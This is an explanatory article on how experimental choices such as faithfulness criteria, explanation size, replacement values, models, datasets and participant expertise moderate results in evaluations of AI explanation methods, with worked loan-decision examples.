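# Moderating Variables in Evaluations of AI Explanations: Which Experimental Factors Change Results on Faithfulness and Usefulness

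## How explanations are tested, and what a moderating variable is

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. People want explanations because most current models calculate their outputs from millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output by reading those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have developed many kinds of explanation, and they test whether an explanation reflects what the model does and whether it helps the person who reads it.

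Experiments on both questions often disagree. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares 37 studies of AI assistance and finds contradictions on several points that matter to designers. For instance, showing users what would have changed the AI's recommendation raised their trust in some studies and only added to their mental work in others. Studies can conflict without any of them being wrong, because they differ in conditions that can change how well an explanation works, such as who took part and how hard the task was. A condition that has this effect is called a moderating variable, or moderator.

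### One loan decision, explained in several forms

A hypothetical loan applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £6,000 on credit cards and has held the same job for six years. A bank refuses her the loan based on its model's output.

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. Here the numbers might be −0.5 for income, −0.3 for card debt and +0.1 for time in the job, with negative numbers counting towards refusal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main ways to calculate these numbers. Some methods delete or replace one input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Others measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. A third kind fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one for inputs close to this case.

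A *rationale* selects a subset of the input as the reason, such as income and card debt, without giving numbers. In text, it is usually a set of highlighted words. Developers often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few features with the highest scores. American law requires something similar from lenders, who must send rejected applicants a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines how banks might pick those reasons when a machine-learning model made the decision.

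A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have agreed at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though offering several changes may be more helpful than offering only the smallest, since some things are easier to alter than others. The applicant learns what to aim for, but nothing about the model's internal logic. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with a reason such as a low credit score, which explains the refusal but doesn't tell her what to do next. The advice holds only if the bank is still using the same model when she reapplies.

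*Example-based explanations* present other cases, such as four earlier applicants with similar incomes and debts whom the model also refused. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) classes counterfactuals as example-based, because the applicant with £45,000 is a hypothetical case. Other examples don't show what would have to change for the model to approve the application.

If the bank uses a language model, there may also be *stated reasoning*, or chain of thought, which is text in which the model sets out steps towards its answer. For example, the model might write that the income is low for a loan of this size and that the card debt takes up part of it, so the application fails. Researchers introduced the technique mainly to make models more accurate, as Sun notes, but it is also used as an explanation. Although the model writes the steps before the answer, they may not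 have determined it, and may instead justify a conclusion the model would have reached anyway.

### Faithfulness, usefulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour or the process behind its output. If the model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, an attribution that ranks income first is unfaithful. *Usefulness* is how much an explanation helps people with tasks such as predicting the model's next decision or spotting a wrong refusal. Both differ from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation looks. A loan officer will find low income a plausible reason whether or not the model used it.

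Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation. The worst case may be that the judge takes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They also constructed a case in which an explanation is useful but completely unfaithful. A system highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and reject the ones with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve, even though the highlighted text played no part in any of the answers. The improvement comes from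 a correlation between how good the explanation looks and whether the model is right, and any such correlation, however weak, will help users. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Conversely, a complete printout of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but useless to a loan officer.

Researchers therefore cannot measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems right. Anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing highlights with those that human annotators chose has the same flaw, because it favors explanations that resemble human reasons. In Sun's comparison of several types of highlight, for example, highlights that linked pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between their agreement with human annotations and one of the standard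 tests of faithfulness.

### Three levels of testing

Most researchers classify evaluations with the scheme in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). It has three levels: scores computed without people, simplified tasks with lay people, and real tasks with real users. Each level is more realistic and more expensive than the one before.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation needs no participants. A typical test of faithfulness removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, in the loan case income and card debt, and runs the model again. If the model still refuses the loan with the same confidence, the explanation scores poorly. Researchers must first choose a model, a set of cases, how many features to remove, what to replace them with, a formula that turns the change in output into a score, and a way to combine the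 scores from many cases. Shanklin and colleagues show that different formulas can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A published table usually has one number per explanation method, and that number depends on all of these choices.

*Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out which change to the input would alter the output. *CoAX* (2026), for example, used the prediction task with 335 people recruited through the online panel Prolific, who saw either no explanation or one of two kinds of feature-based explanation. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases in a fixed order and received feedback. They then predicted the AI's decisions on 18 cases with the explanation on the screen and 18 without it. The study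 excluded a further 165 people who failed a comprehension check. Its results therefore describe the two-thirds of recruits who understood the display after a tutorial, while a product for the general public would also have to serve the remaining third. Studies of this kind normally hold constant the amount of practice, feedback, display, case difficulty and AI accuracy, and draw all participants from one pool.

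*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users, on their own work or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help at the same task. The profession, AI system, interface and working routine are all fixed, usually because only one of each is available. Samples are also small. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) had eight participants, all professionals who score sleep recordings. Many others declined, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that they would be giving away expert knowledge. A study with eight participants can show a good deal about how an explanation fits into the work, but very little about whether it helps beginners more than veterans.

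Tests with people are rare at either level. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and identified human studies in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, since they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and a paper can report an experiment without using one. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which they cite, put the share at about one in five. Many of the 128 papers did not disclose the participants' expertise, 13 did not give the number of participants, and college students often stood in for the doctors or pilots who were supposed to use the system. A similar pattern appears in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 studies of how far people rely on AI advice.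 Twenty of the studies used lay users or crowd workers, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

### What a moderator is

According to *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024), researchers who test new kinds of explanation prefer fictional scenarios under controlled conditions because these reduce distortion from outside influences. However, a single study that holds conditions fixed covers only one setting, so it cannot show whether the result would have been different in another.

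In the classic definition from psychology, a moderator is a variable that affects the direction or strength of the relation between a cause and an outcome (Baron and Kenny, 1986, *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*). In studies of AI explanations, the cause is usually whether people see an explanation, and the outcome is a measure such as the accuracy of their decisions. If explanations help new loan officers more than experienced ones, experience is a moderator.

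A *mediator* is a step on the way from cause to outcome. If explanations make loan officers read each application more slowly, and slower reading leads to better decisions, then reading time is a mediator. Baron and Kenny use moderators to specify when an effect occurs and mediators to explain how or why it occurs.

A *confounder* is a common cause of both the factor being studied and the outcome. If officers may choose whether to open the explanation, the experienced ones might open it more often and also make better decisions regardless of it. The explanation would then look helpful even if it did nothing. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning people to conditions, one of the remedies described in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024). However, random assignment does not remove a moderator. It gives an unbiased estimate of the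 average effect among the participants, but that average still depends on who they were.

The same variable can be a moderator or a mediator. An officer's knowledge of the model, for example, may moderate the effect of an explanation if she had it before the experiment, or mediate that effect if she gained it by reading the explanation. Researchers cannot tell these roles apart from statistics alone, as Schuler and colleagues stress, so they have to decide on a variable's role in advance from what they know of the situation.

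To test for moderation, analysts usually fit a regression of this form:

outcome = a + b·explanation + c·factor + d·(explanation × factor)

The variable *explanation* is 1 for people who see an explanation and 0 for everyone else, and *factor* is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. Then *a* is the novices' accuracy without explanations, *b* is how much explanations add to it, and *c* is how much more accurate experts are than novices without explanations. The moderation is *d*, the amount by which the effect of explanations on experts differs from the effect on novices. The effect for either group is b + d·factor, which doesn't depend on *c*, so experts can be far better at the task and still benefit from explanations as much as novices do.

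Invented figures show what this can do to a literature:

| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| Experts | 75% | 71% | −4 points |

Here b is 8 and d is −12. One team recruits a sample with 75% novices and measures an average effect of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = +5 points. Another runs the same experiment with 25% novices and gets 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 4 = −1. The first team concludes that explanations help and the second that they do slight harm, though only the proportion of novices differs. A third team with one-third novices would find no average effect. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would make each team's estimate more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

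When the factor is a quantity, such as years of experience, the equation assumes that the effect changes by the same amount with each additional year. Baron and Kenny point out that the effect may instead accelerate or jump at some threshold, and a linear equation can fail to detect either pattern.

The equation also works for faithfulness. The outcome is a faithfulness score, the explanation term distinguishes two attribution methods, and the factor is a test setting or task type. Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated that results could vary by task when they suggested that a method might be faithful for judging the sentiment of film reviews but unfaithful for answering questions.

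In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed possible moderators of usefulness as hypotheses for experiments, including the time available, the user's expertise, and the number and form of the units in an explanation. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, points to another possible moderator, which is whether the person or the AI does better alone.

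*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) provides an example of a moderation test. The researchers added explanations written by a language model to charts meant to explain a model. The added text increased trust more among people who used AI often than among people who seldom did (the coefficient corresponding to *d* was 0.189, with a p-value of 0.002). But the outcome was self-reported trust, which may rise without any gain in what participants can do, and the study's two measures of experience with AI gave opposite results. The researchers also compared charts about single decisions with charts about the whole model and found no significant interaction. They rightly declined to conclude that the kind of chart makes no difference, since an experiment can easily be too small to detect a difference.

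### Changes of size and changes of direction

Some moderators change only the size of an effect. If explanations raised novices' accuracy by 8 points and experts' by 2, experience would still be a moderator, but the bank could give explanations to everyone. In the invented figures above, the effect changes direction, so the best policy is to show explanations to novices and withhold them from experts. Medical statisticians call the first pattern a quantitative interaction and the second a qualitative interaction. Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015) explain in *Quint* that, for medical treatments, only a qualitative interaction means that different groups should receive different treatments. A difference in size can still matter, since a gain of 2 points may not justify the extra reading time.

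A change in an effect's direction is also a more robust finding than a difference in its size, because a difference in size can depend on the scale. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* warns of this problem for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a decision is correct. Suppose that explanations raise novices from 50% to 60% correct and experts from 90% to 95%. Novices gain twice as much in percentage points, but their odds of being correct (the ratio of right to wrong answers) rise by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 2.1 for experts. Both groups improve on either scale, but which group improves more depends on the scale used.

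A moderator changes which of two explanations is better only if it reverses the direction of the difference between them. Suppose counterfactuals add 8 points for novices and 2 for experts, while feature attributions add 6 for novices and 5 for experts. Counterfactuals are then the better choice for novices and attributions for experts, even though a study comparing either kind with no explanation would find that expertise changes only the size of the benefit.

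## Which faithfulness criterion is used, and how large the explanation is

A faithfulness criterion is a formula or test that scores how faithful an explanation is. The choice of criterion is a moderator because it can change which of two explanations scores higher. The model, the dataset and the number of features in the explanation are also moderators.

### Why two criteria can disagree

Three common criteria use a score s, which is how strongly the model supports its output, such as the probability it gives to refusing a loan. The first two apply to a rationale R:

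- *Sufficiency* = s(full input) − s(only R). The tester keeps only the features in R and measures how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* = s(full input) − s(input without R). The tester removes the features in R and measures how far the score falls. Higher is better.

*Infidelity* applies to feature attributions. The tester changes the input x in many ways, subtracting an amount I each time. The attribution φ predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, which is each feature's importance multiplied by its change, summed over the features. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, and lower is better:

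infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or received a court judgment for debt, and an applicant has both on her record. The model's score is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A rationale that names only the missed payment has a sufficiency of 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible, because the missed payment alone is enough for a refusal. Its comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, because the model still refuses her for the court judgment after the tester removes the missed payment, but on this criterion 0 is the worst score this model allows.

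Adding one more feature can make the two criteria rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the refusal score is 0.9 if an applicant has either mark or both, plus 0.1 if the applicant has high card debt. An applicant with both marks and high card debt then scores 1.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
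| Card debt | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |

The missed payment is the better explanation under sufficiency, and card debt is the better one under comprehensiveness. This is because the missed payment is one of two marks that duplicate each other. The duplication makes no difference when the tester keeps only one of the two marks, but it hides their importance when the tester removes only one, because the model can still get the same information from the other.

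Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.1. An attribution with those values has an infidelity of zero, even though it gives no importance to the two marks behind nine-tenths of the score. If the tester also clears both marks at once, the score falls by 0.9, but the attribution predicts no fall. No attribution could fit all these changes, because each mark would need a value of 0 and the two values would have to add up to 0.9.

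Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three criteria can conflict. Their model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the conflict does not depend on a strangely behaved model. They compare three attributions, and for the rationale criteria they keep the two highest-ranked features of each:

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
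|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution wins under one criterion, and the one with perfect infidelity comes last on the other two.

The ranking of working explanation methods also depends on how error is measured. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) limited three methods to five features each and compared them on two kinds of error. The first was the average error over inputs near the original, and the second covered only the nearby inputs that match the original on the features the explanation names. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for nearby inputs, had an advantage on the first measure, but the three methods ranked differently on the second.

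### The choices inside a criterion

Shanklin and colleagues break a criterion down into three choices: which inputs the tester compares with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how the tester combines the results into one score. They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Seven of them are:

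| Criterion | Inputs compared with the original | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | Score changes as the attribution predicts | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Score falls further when the replaced features have a higher total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Score falls | Single comparison |
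| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features replaced step by step | Score falls | Mean over steps |
| Prediction gap on important features | Random noise added to top-ranked features | Score changes in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Score stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked parts restored step by step to a blurred image | Score is high | Mean over steps |

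The prediction gap improves when removing the named features changes the model's output in either direction, while comprehensiveness improves only when the probability of the predicted class falls. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant whose six years in the same job count in her favour. Removing those years makes the refusal more certain, so an explanation that names them scores better on the prediction gap and worse on comprehensiveness.

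Shanklin and colleagues use this comparison to argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation can be accurate only if it contains a definite claim, and a list of features does not. "Missed payment" could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment, which is false in the example with two marks, or that the missed payment was enough for a refusal, which is true. Someone has to choose which claim is meant, and in their view the explanation's purpose must justify the choice. They make the argument only for attributions and rationales, and their scheme leaves out tests that retrain the model after removing features.

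### Reasons for a credit denial

They test this on American credit-denial notices. The official interpretation of the rules requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it prescribes no method for choosing them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one in 2022. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history. Each factor's share is its Shapley value, which is calculated by switching the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of each switch. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

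The notice is meant to show the applicant where she fell short of approval, which fairly clearly favours using someone who only just qualified as the reference profile. One example method in the official interpretation compares her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

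Factors that act together are harder to explain. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to her risk score only when combined. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank has the wrong figure for her credit use, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

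The alternative of ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two marks triggers the same penalty, as with the missed payment and the court judgment. Correcting only one changes nothing, so both are ranked as having no effect. The purpose of the notice therefore narrows the choice of criterion, but a regulator would still have to decide how to treat joint effects, and some applicants would get a less helpful notice whichever way it decided.

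### Measurement error or different questions

An older view is that there is one true degree of faithfulness and that the criteria measure it badly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett and colleagues examined criteria for saliency maps, or image attributions. They had no correct explanations to compare with, so they could not test whether a criterion measured the right thing, only whether it was consistent. As *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) explains, one of these tests checks whether a criterion ranks the explanation methods similarly from image to image. Another checks whether the images that score high with one method also score high with the others. The criteria were unreliable for the model in the study. They also correlated weakly with one another, and according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method that came first on one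 criterion often came last on another.

Weak correlation between criteria could mean that the criteria are poor measures or that they measure different things well. When a single criterion gives inconsistent results across images, error seems more likely, but a method may also be more faithful on some images than on others. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledged that they could not identify the cause because the model, method and criterion were too closely linked.

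To deal with the lack of known correct explanations, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested faithfulness criteria on transparent models in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024). They took the true explanation of these models to be known, and counted a criterion as incorrect if it did not give that explanation a perfect score. They concluded that some criteria "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". But a transparent model does not always have a single correct attribution. The rule in the loan model with two marks is easy to read, yet the importance of the missed payment is 0 if the tester removes it, 1 if the tester keeps only it, and 0.5 by Shapley values. Tests like theirs can expose a defective criterion once someone has decided what the attribution should mean.

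Another argument for a single target is mathematical. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves that one attribution would be the best possible under ten criteria at once if its totals for the removed features track the model's responses as well as possible for every collection of removals. The loan model with three features has no such attribution. Removing card debt alone lowers the score more than removing the court judgment alone, so card debt would need the higher number. But removing the judgment and the missed payment together lowers the score by 0.9, while removing card debt and the missed payment together lowers it by 0.1, so the judgment would need the higher number. Such an attribution does exist if each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. In that case, sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank any two rationales of the same size the same way.

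Measurement error does occur. For example, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings in deletion and insertion tests depend on what replaces the removed parts. But measurement error cannot explain why the criteria conflict in the loan example, where every score is exact. That example supports Shanklin and colleagues better than their point that the rewritten criteria define different quantities. Different quantities can measure the same thing, as the height of a mercury column and the electrical resistance of a wire both measure temperature.

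*Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises researchers to use several criteria and report where the criteria disagree. Some criteria favour explanation methods that work in a similar way to the criterion itself, so readers need to know how each one is calculated. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested three explanation methods on 32 datasets. One of them, Feature Ablation, replaces each feature in turn and measures the change in the output. Faithfulness Estimate, one of the criteria, also changes features and compares the effects with the attribution. On cases that all the models classified correctly, Feature Ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 on this criterion, depending on how accurate the models were. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations,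 averaged 0.28 to 0.57, and LIME averaged −0.08 to 0.28. On a second criterion, Selectivity, the averages of the three methods were never more than about 0.04 apart, so a paper that reported only Faithfulness Estimate would have made Feature Ablation look clearly better than the other two.

### The size of the explanation

A longer rationale usually scores better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, whichever features it includes. Sufficiency improves because keeping more features leaves the input closer to the original, and comprehensiveness improves because removing more features leaves the model with less information. A rationale that includes an entire loan application has perfect sufficiency but doesn't show which features the model relied on.

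*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) measured this effect on text, with both criteria rescaled so that higher is better. Scores rose with explanation length for every attribution method, and even for random attributions. Both scores also improved when *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) doubled the maximum length of its rationales. But in the 2023 study, comprehensiveness depended less on explanation length in a dataset whose texts averaged 365 tokens (words or parts of words), probably because important words were repeated and deleting one mention left the others in place.

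Some criteria favour short explanations instead. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) used tests that randomly alter a language model's input and check whether its written explanation reflects the alteration. Most of the alterations hardly affected the model's predictions, and because of this imbalance the tests gave higher scores to shorter explanations.

Explanation size can also change how methods compare. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) tested four methods that rank the columns of a database by their importance to a model. In a task on paper citations, all four ranked the same column first, so their scores were identical when the test used only the top column. At most other sizes, one method scored very differently from the rest.

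Testers can average scores over several explanation sizes, and a common version of sufficiency and comprehensiveness uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Testers can also try to infer the right size from the scores. *F-Fidelity* (2024) resized images of digits so that the digit filled 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the picture. With suitable test settings, the curve of scores changed direction where the fraction removed matched the digit's share. Removing 10% of the picture could take out the whole digit when it filled 10%, but less than half of it when it filled 25%, so removing a fixed percentage is a different test for different inputs.

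Averaging does not help when explanations come in units of different sizes. Sun compares highlights made of single words, word pairs and phrase pairs. A phrase pair usually contains more than two words, so a test of the top three items would remove far more text for phrase pairs than for the other two types. Sun's procedure, first published in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), counts the different words in the top phrase pairs for each input. It then adds single words or word pairs, in order of importance, until they reach the same count. If the top three phrase pairs contain 12 different words, the test also uses the top 12 single words. A comparison with randomly chosen text of the same average size shows how much of a score comes from size alone.

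Sun ran 12 comparisons, covering two models, two datasets and three ways of calculating importance. Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven and word pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs never had the best comprehensiveness, but they had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons, against three for single words. The two criteria therefore still conflict when explanations are the same size. The sufficiency result is less certain because the formula adds a point when the model's prediction stays the same, but the charts mark lower scores as better. Another drawback is that matching sizes pads the single-word explanations with words that the method ranked low.

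### Models and datasets

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on the model, so the same highlighted words can score well with one model and badly with another. The model can also change which explanation method is best. Guo and colleagues ranked 15 methods on each of ten faithfulness criteria and averaged the ranks. The table shows the results for two of the methods on the same set of retinal scans with three image classifiers, where a rank of 1 is best.

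| Method | DeiT | EfficientNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 4.2 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 12.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score back through the network layer by layer, does much worse than Kernel SHAP on DeiT and much better on the other two models. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the order also reverses between DeiT (7.0 for Kernel SHAP, 10.2 for layer-wise relevance propagation) and EfficientNet (5.9 and 5.0), but the gaps are much smaller.

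These figures need some caution because ranks don't show how far apart the underlying scores were, and an average over ten criteria hides conflicts between them. Kernel SHAP also used only ten samples per explanation, so its estimates were probably noisy, which may account for some of its changes in rank.

A more convincing reversal involves Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, neither of which relies on random sampling. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one, while DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on those two inputs. Guo and colleagues ranked both, this time among nine methods, on small neural networks trained on tabular data. On a health survey, Integrated Gradients did better, with an average rank of 2.8 to DeepLIFT's 4.4. On data about wholesale customers' purchases, DeepLIFT did better,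 with an average rank of 2.3 to Integrated Gradients' 5.2. Each dataset had its own trained network, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

Scores for a single method can vary just as much. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, LIME's average Faithfulness Estimate per model ranged from −0.54 to 0.98 on correctly classified cases, where 1 means full agreement with the model's behaviour and −1 the reverse. More accurate models did not consistently get more faithful explanations. The researchers suspect that dataset complexity matters more, but the only aspect of it they correlated with the scores was the number of features, and that correlation was only weak to moderate.

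## What replaces the removed parts

Many faithfulness tests remove part of an input and run the model again, but a loan model that requires an income figure cannot run without one. The tester therefore has to substitute another figure, called the replacement value or, in many papers, the baseline. Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because she earns only £30,000. Replacing her income with zero makes the refusal more certain, so her income appears to have counted in her favour, but if the tester uses the average income of approved applicants instead, the refusal becomes less certain and her income appears to be a reason for it.

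### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test, also called pixel flipping, is one of the most common tests of feature attributions for images. It has four steps:

1. The attribution method ranks the pixels from most to least important.
2. The tester replaces the top-ranked pixels, runs the model and records its score for the original class.
3. The tester replaces the next pixels in the ranking and records the score again, until nothing of the original image is left.
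4. The tester plots the scores as a curve and calculates the area under it.

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) explains that a smaller area is better because a good ranking makes the score fall early. The insertion test instead starts with an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels in order of importance. A good ranking then makes the score rise early, so a larger area is better.

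### Two winners on one linear model

The replacement value can determine which method scores better, even for a very simple model. For example, f(x) = −3x₁ − x₂ outputs 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 at x = (−0.2, −2). *Gradient times input* multiplies each feature's weight by its value, which gives 0.6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so it ranks x₂ first. The *absolute gradient* uses only the size of the weights, 3 and 1, so it ranks x₁ first.

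| Replacement value | Score after replacing x₁ | Score after replacing x₂ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.0 | 0.6 | Gradient times input |
| Original value plus random noise with a mean of 0.5 | 1.1 on average | 2.1 on average | Absolute gradient |

Once both features are replaced, the score is the same whichever went first, so the orders differ in area under the curve only because of the score after the first replacement. Insertion ranks the two orders the same way as deletion for each type of replacement value. Starting from zeros, restoring x₂ first raises the score to 2.0, compared with 0.6 for x₁. Starting from the noisy values, restoring x₁ first raises it to 2.1, compared with 1.1 for x₂.

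Both methods describe the model correctly. In a linear model, replacing a feature lowers the score by its weight times the difference between the old value and the new one. When the new value is zero, the drop equals gradient times input. When the tester adds noise, the average size of the difference is the same for every feature, so only the weights matter.

*Back to the Baseline* proves that with zero as the replacement value, gradient times input is optimal for every linear model, as are three other methods that rank the features in the same order. It also concludes that the plain gradient is optimal for added noise, but the proof has a sign error. Noise with a positive mean lowers the score fastest when it is added first to the feature with the most negative weight, and the absolute gradient is optimal in the example only because both weights are negative. Noise with a mean of zero would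 leave a linear model's average score unchanged, so no ranking would be better than another.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

Replacing pixels can create an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data used to train the model, such as a photograph with hundreds of scattered black pixels. If the score then falls, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be responding to the strange pattern. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that both causes affected pixel flipping, which it ran using zeros and random noise as replacements.

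The second cause can change a diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier's output changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Blacking out patches systematically pushed its predictions towards "healthy" across many scans, even when the researchers avoided the central patches where a tumour was most likely. A deletion test would count some of that shift as evidence about which pixels matter.

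Strange inputs also make cheating possible. A lender could build a model that uses race for real applications but switches to a harmless rule when an application looks artificial. An explanation method that replaces features would then mostly describe the harmless rule.

### Eleven replacement values for images

*Back to the Baseline* tests how the choice of replacement value affects the deletion rankings of more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The 11 values tested include zero, the average colour of the dataset, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The rankings changed considerably from one value to the next, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable value.

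Insertion rankings were much more stable. The researchers also measured how unusual each altered image was for the model, using the distance between the model's internal representation of that image and its representation of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so it favours methods whose first few pixels make the image look normal again, and those pixels are not necessarily the ones behind the original prediction. The stability also depends on the model. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, insertion rankings varied somewhat too, and deletion rankings were as unstable as before.

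A good replacement value would remove information and keep the image in distribution. None of the 11 values tested did both, and the more information a value removed, the further it pushed the images out of distribution. Most did not even remove all the information, since the classifier still confidently predicted some class when they replaced the whole image. A network may have learned to associate something with a grey square that looks empty to a person.

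The researchers therefore made a separate replacement image for each model. They searched for an image that produces only zeros in the second-to-last layer, so that the final scores come entirely from the last layer's fixed offsets. To keep the image fairly natural, they set the strength of each spatial frequency to the dataset's average. The resulting images differed greatly between models and offered a better trade-off than the other replacement values.

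Part of that success follows from the design, because an image with zero activations cannot be very far from the training image with the smallest activations. The search may also fail to find the best image. More importantly, a better trade-off does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

### Other remedies

Testers can also fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, the tester removes the snow, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's score hardly changes, so the faithful attribution fails the test.

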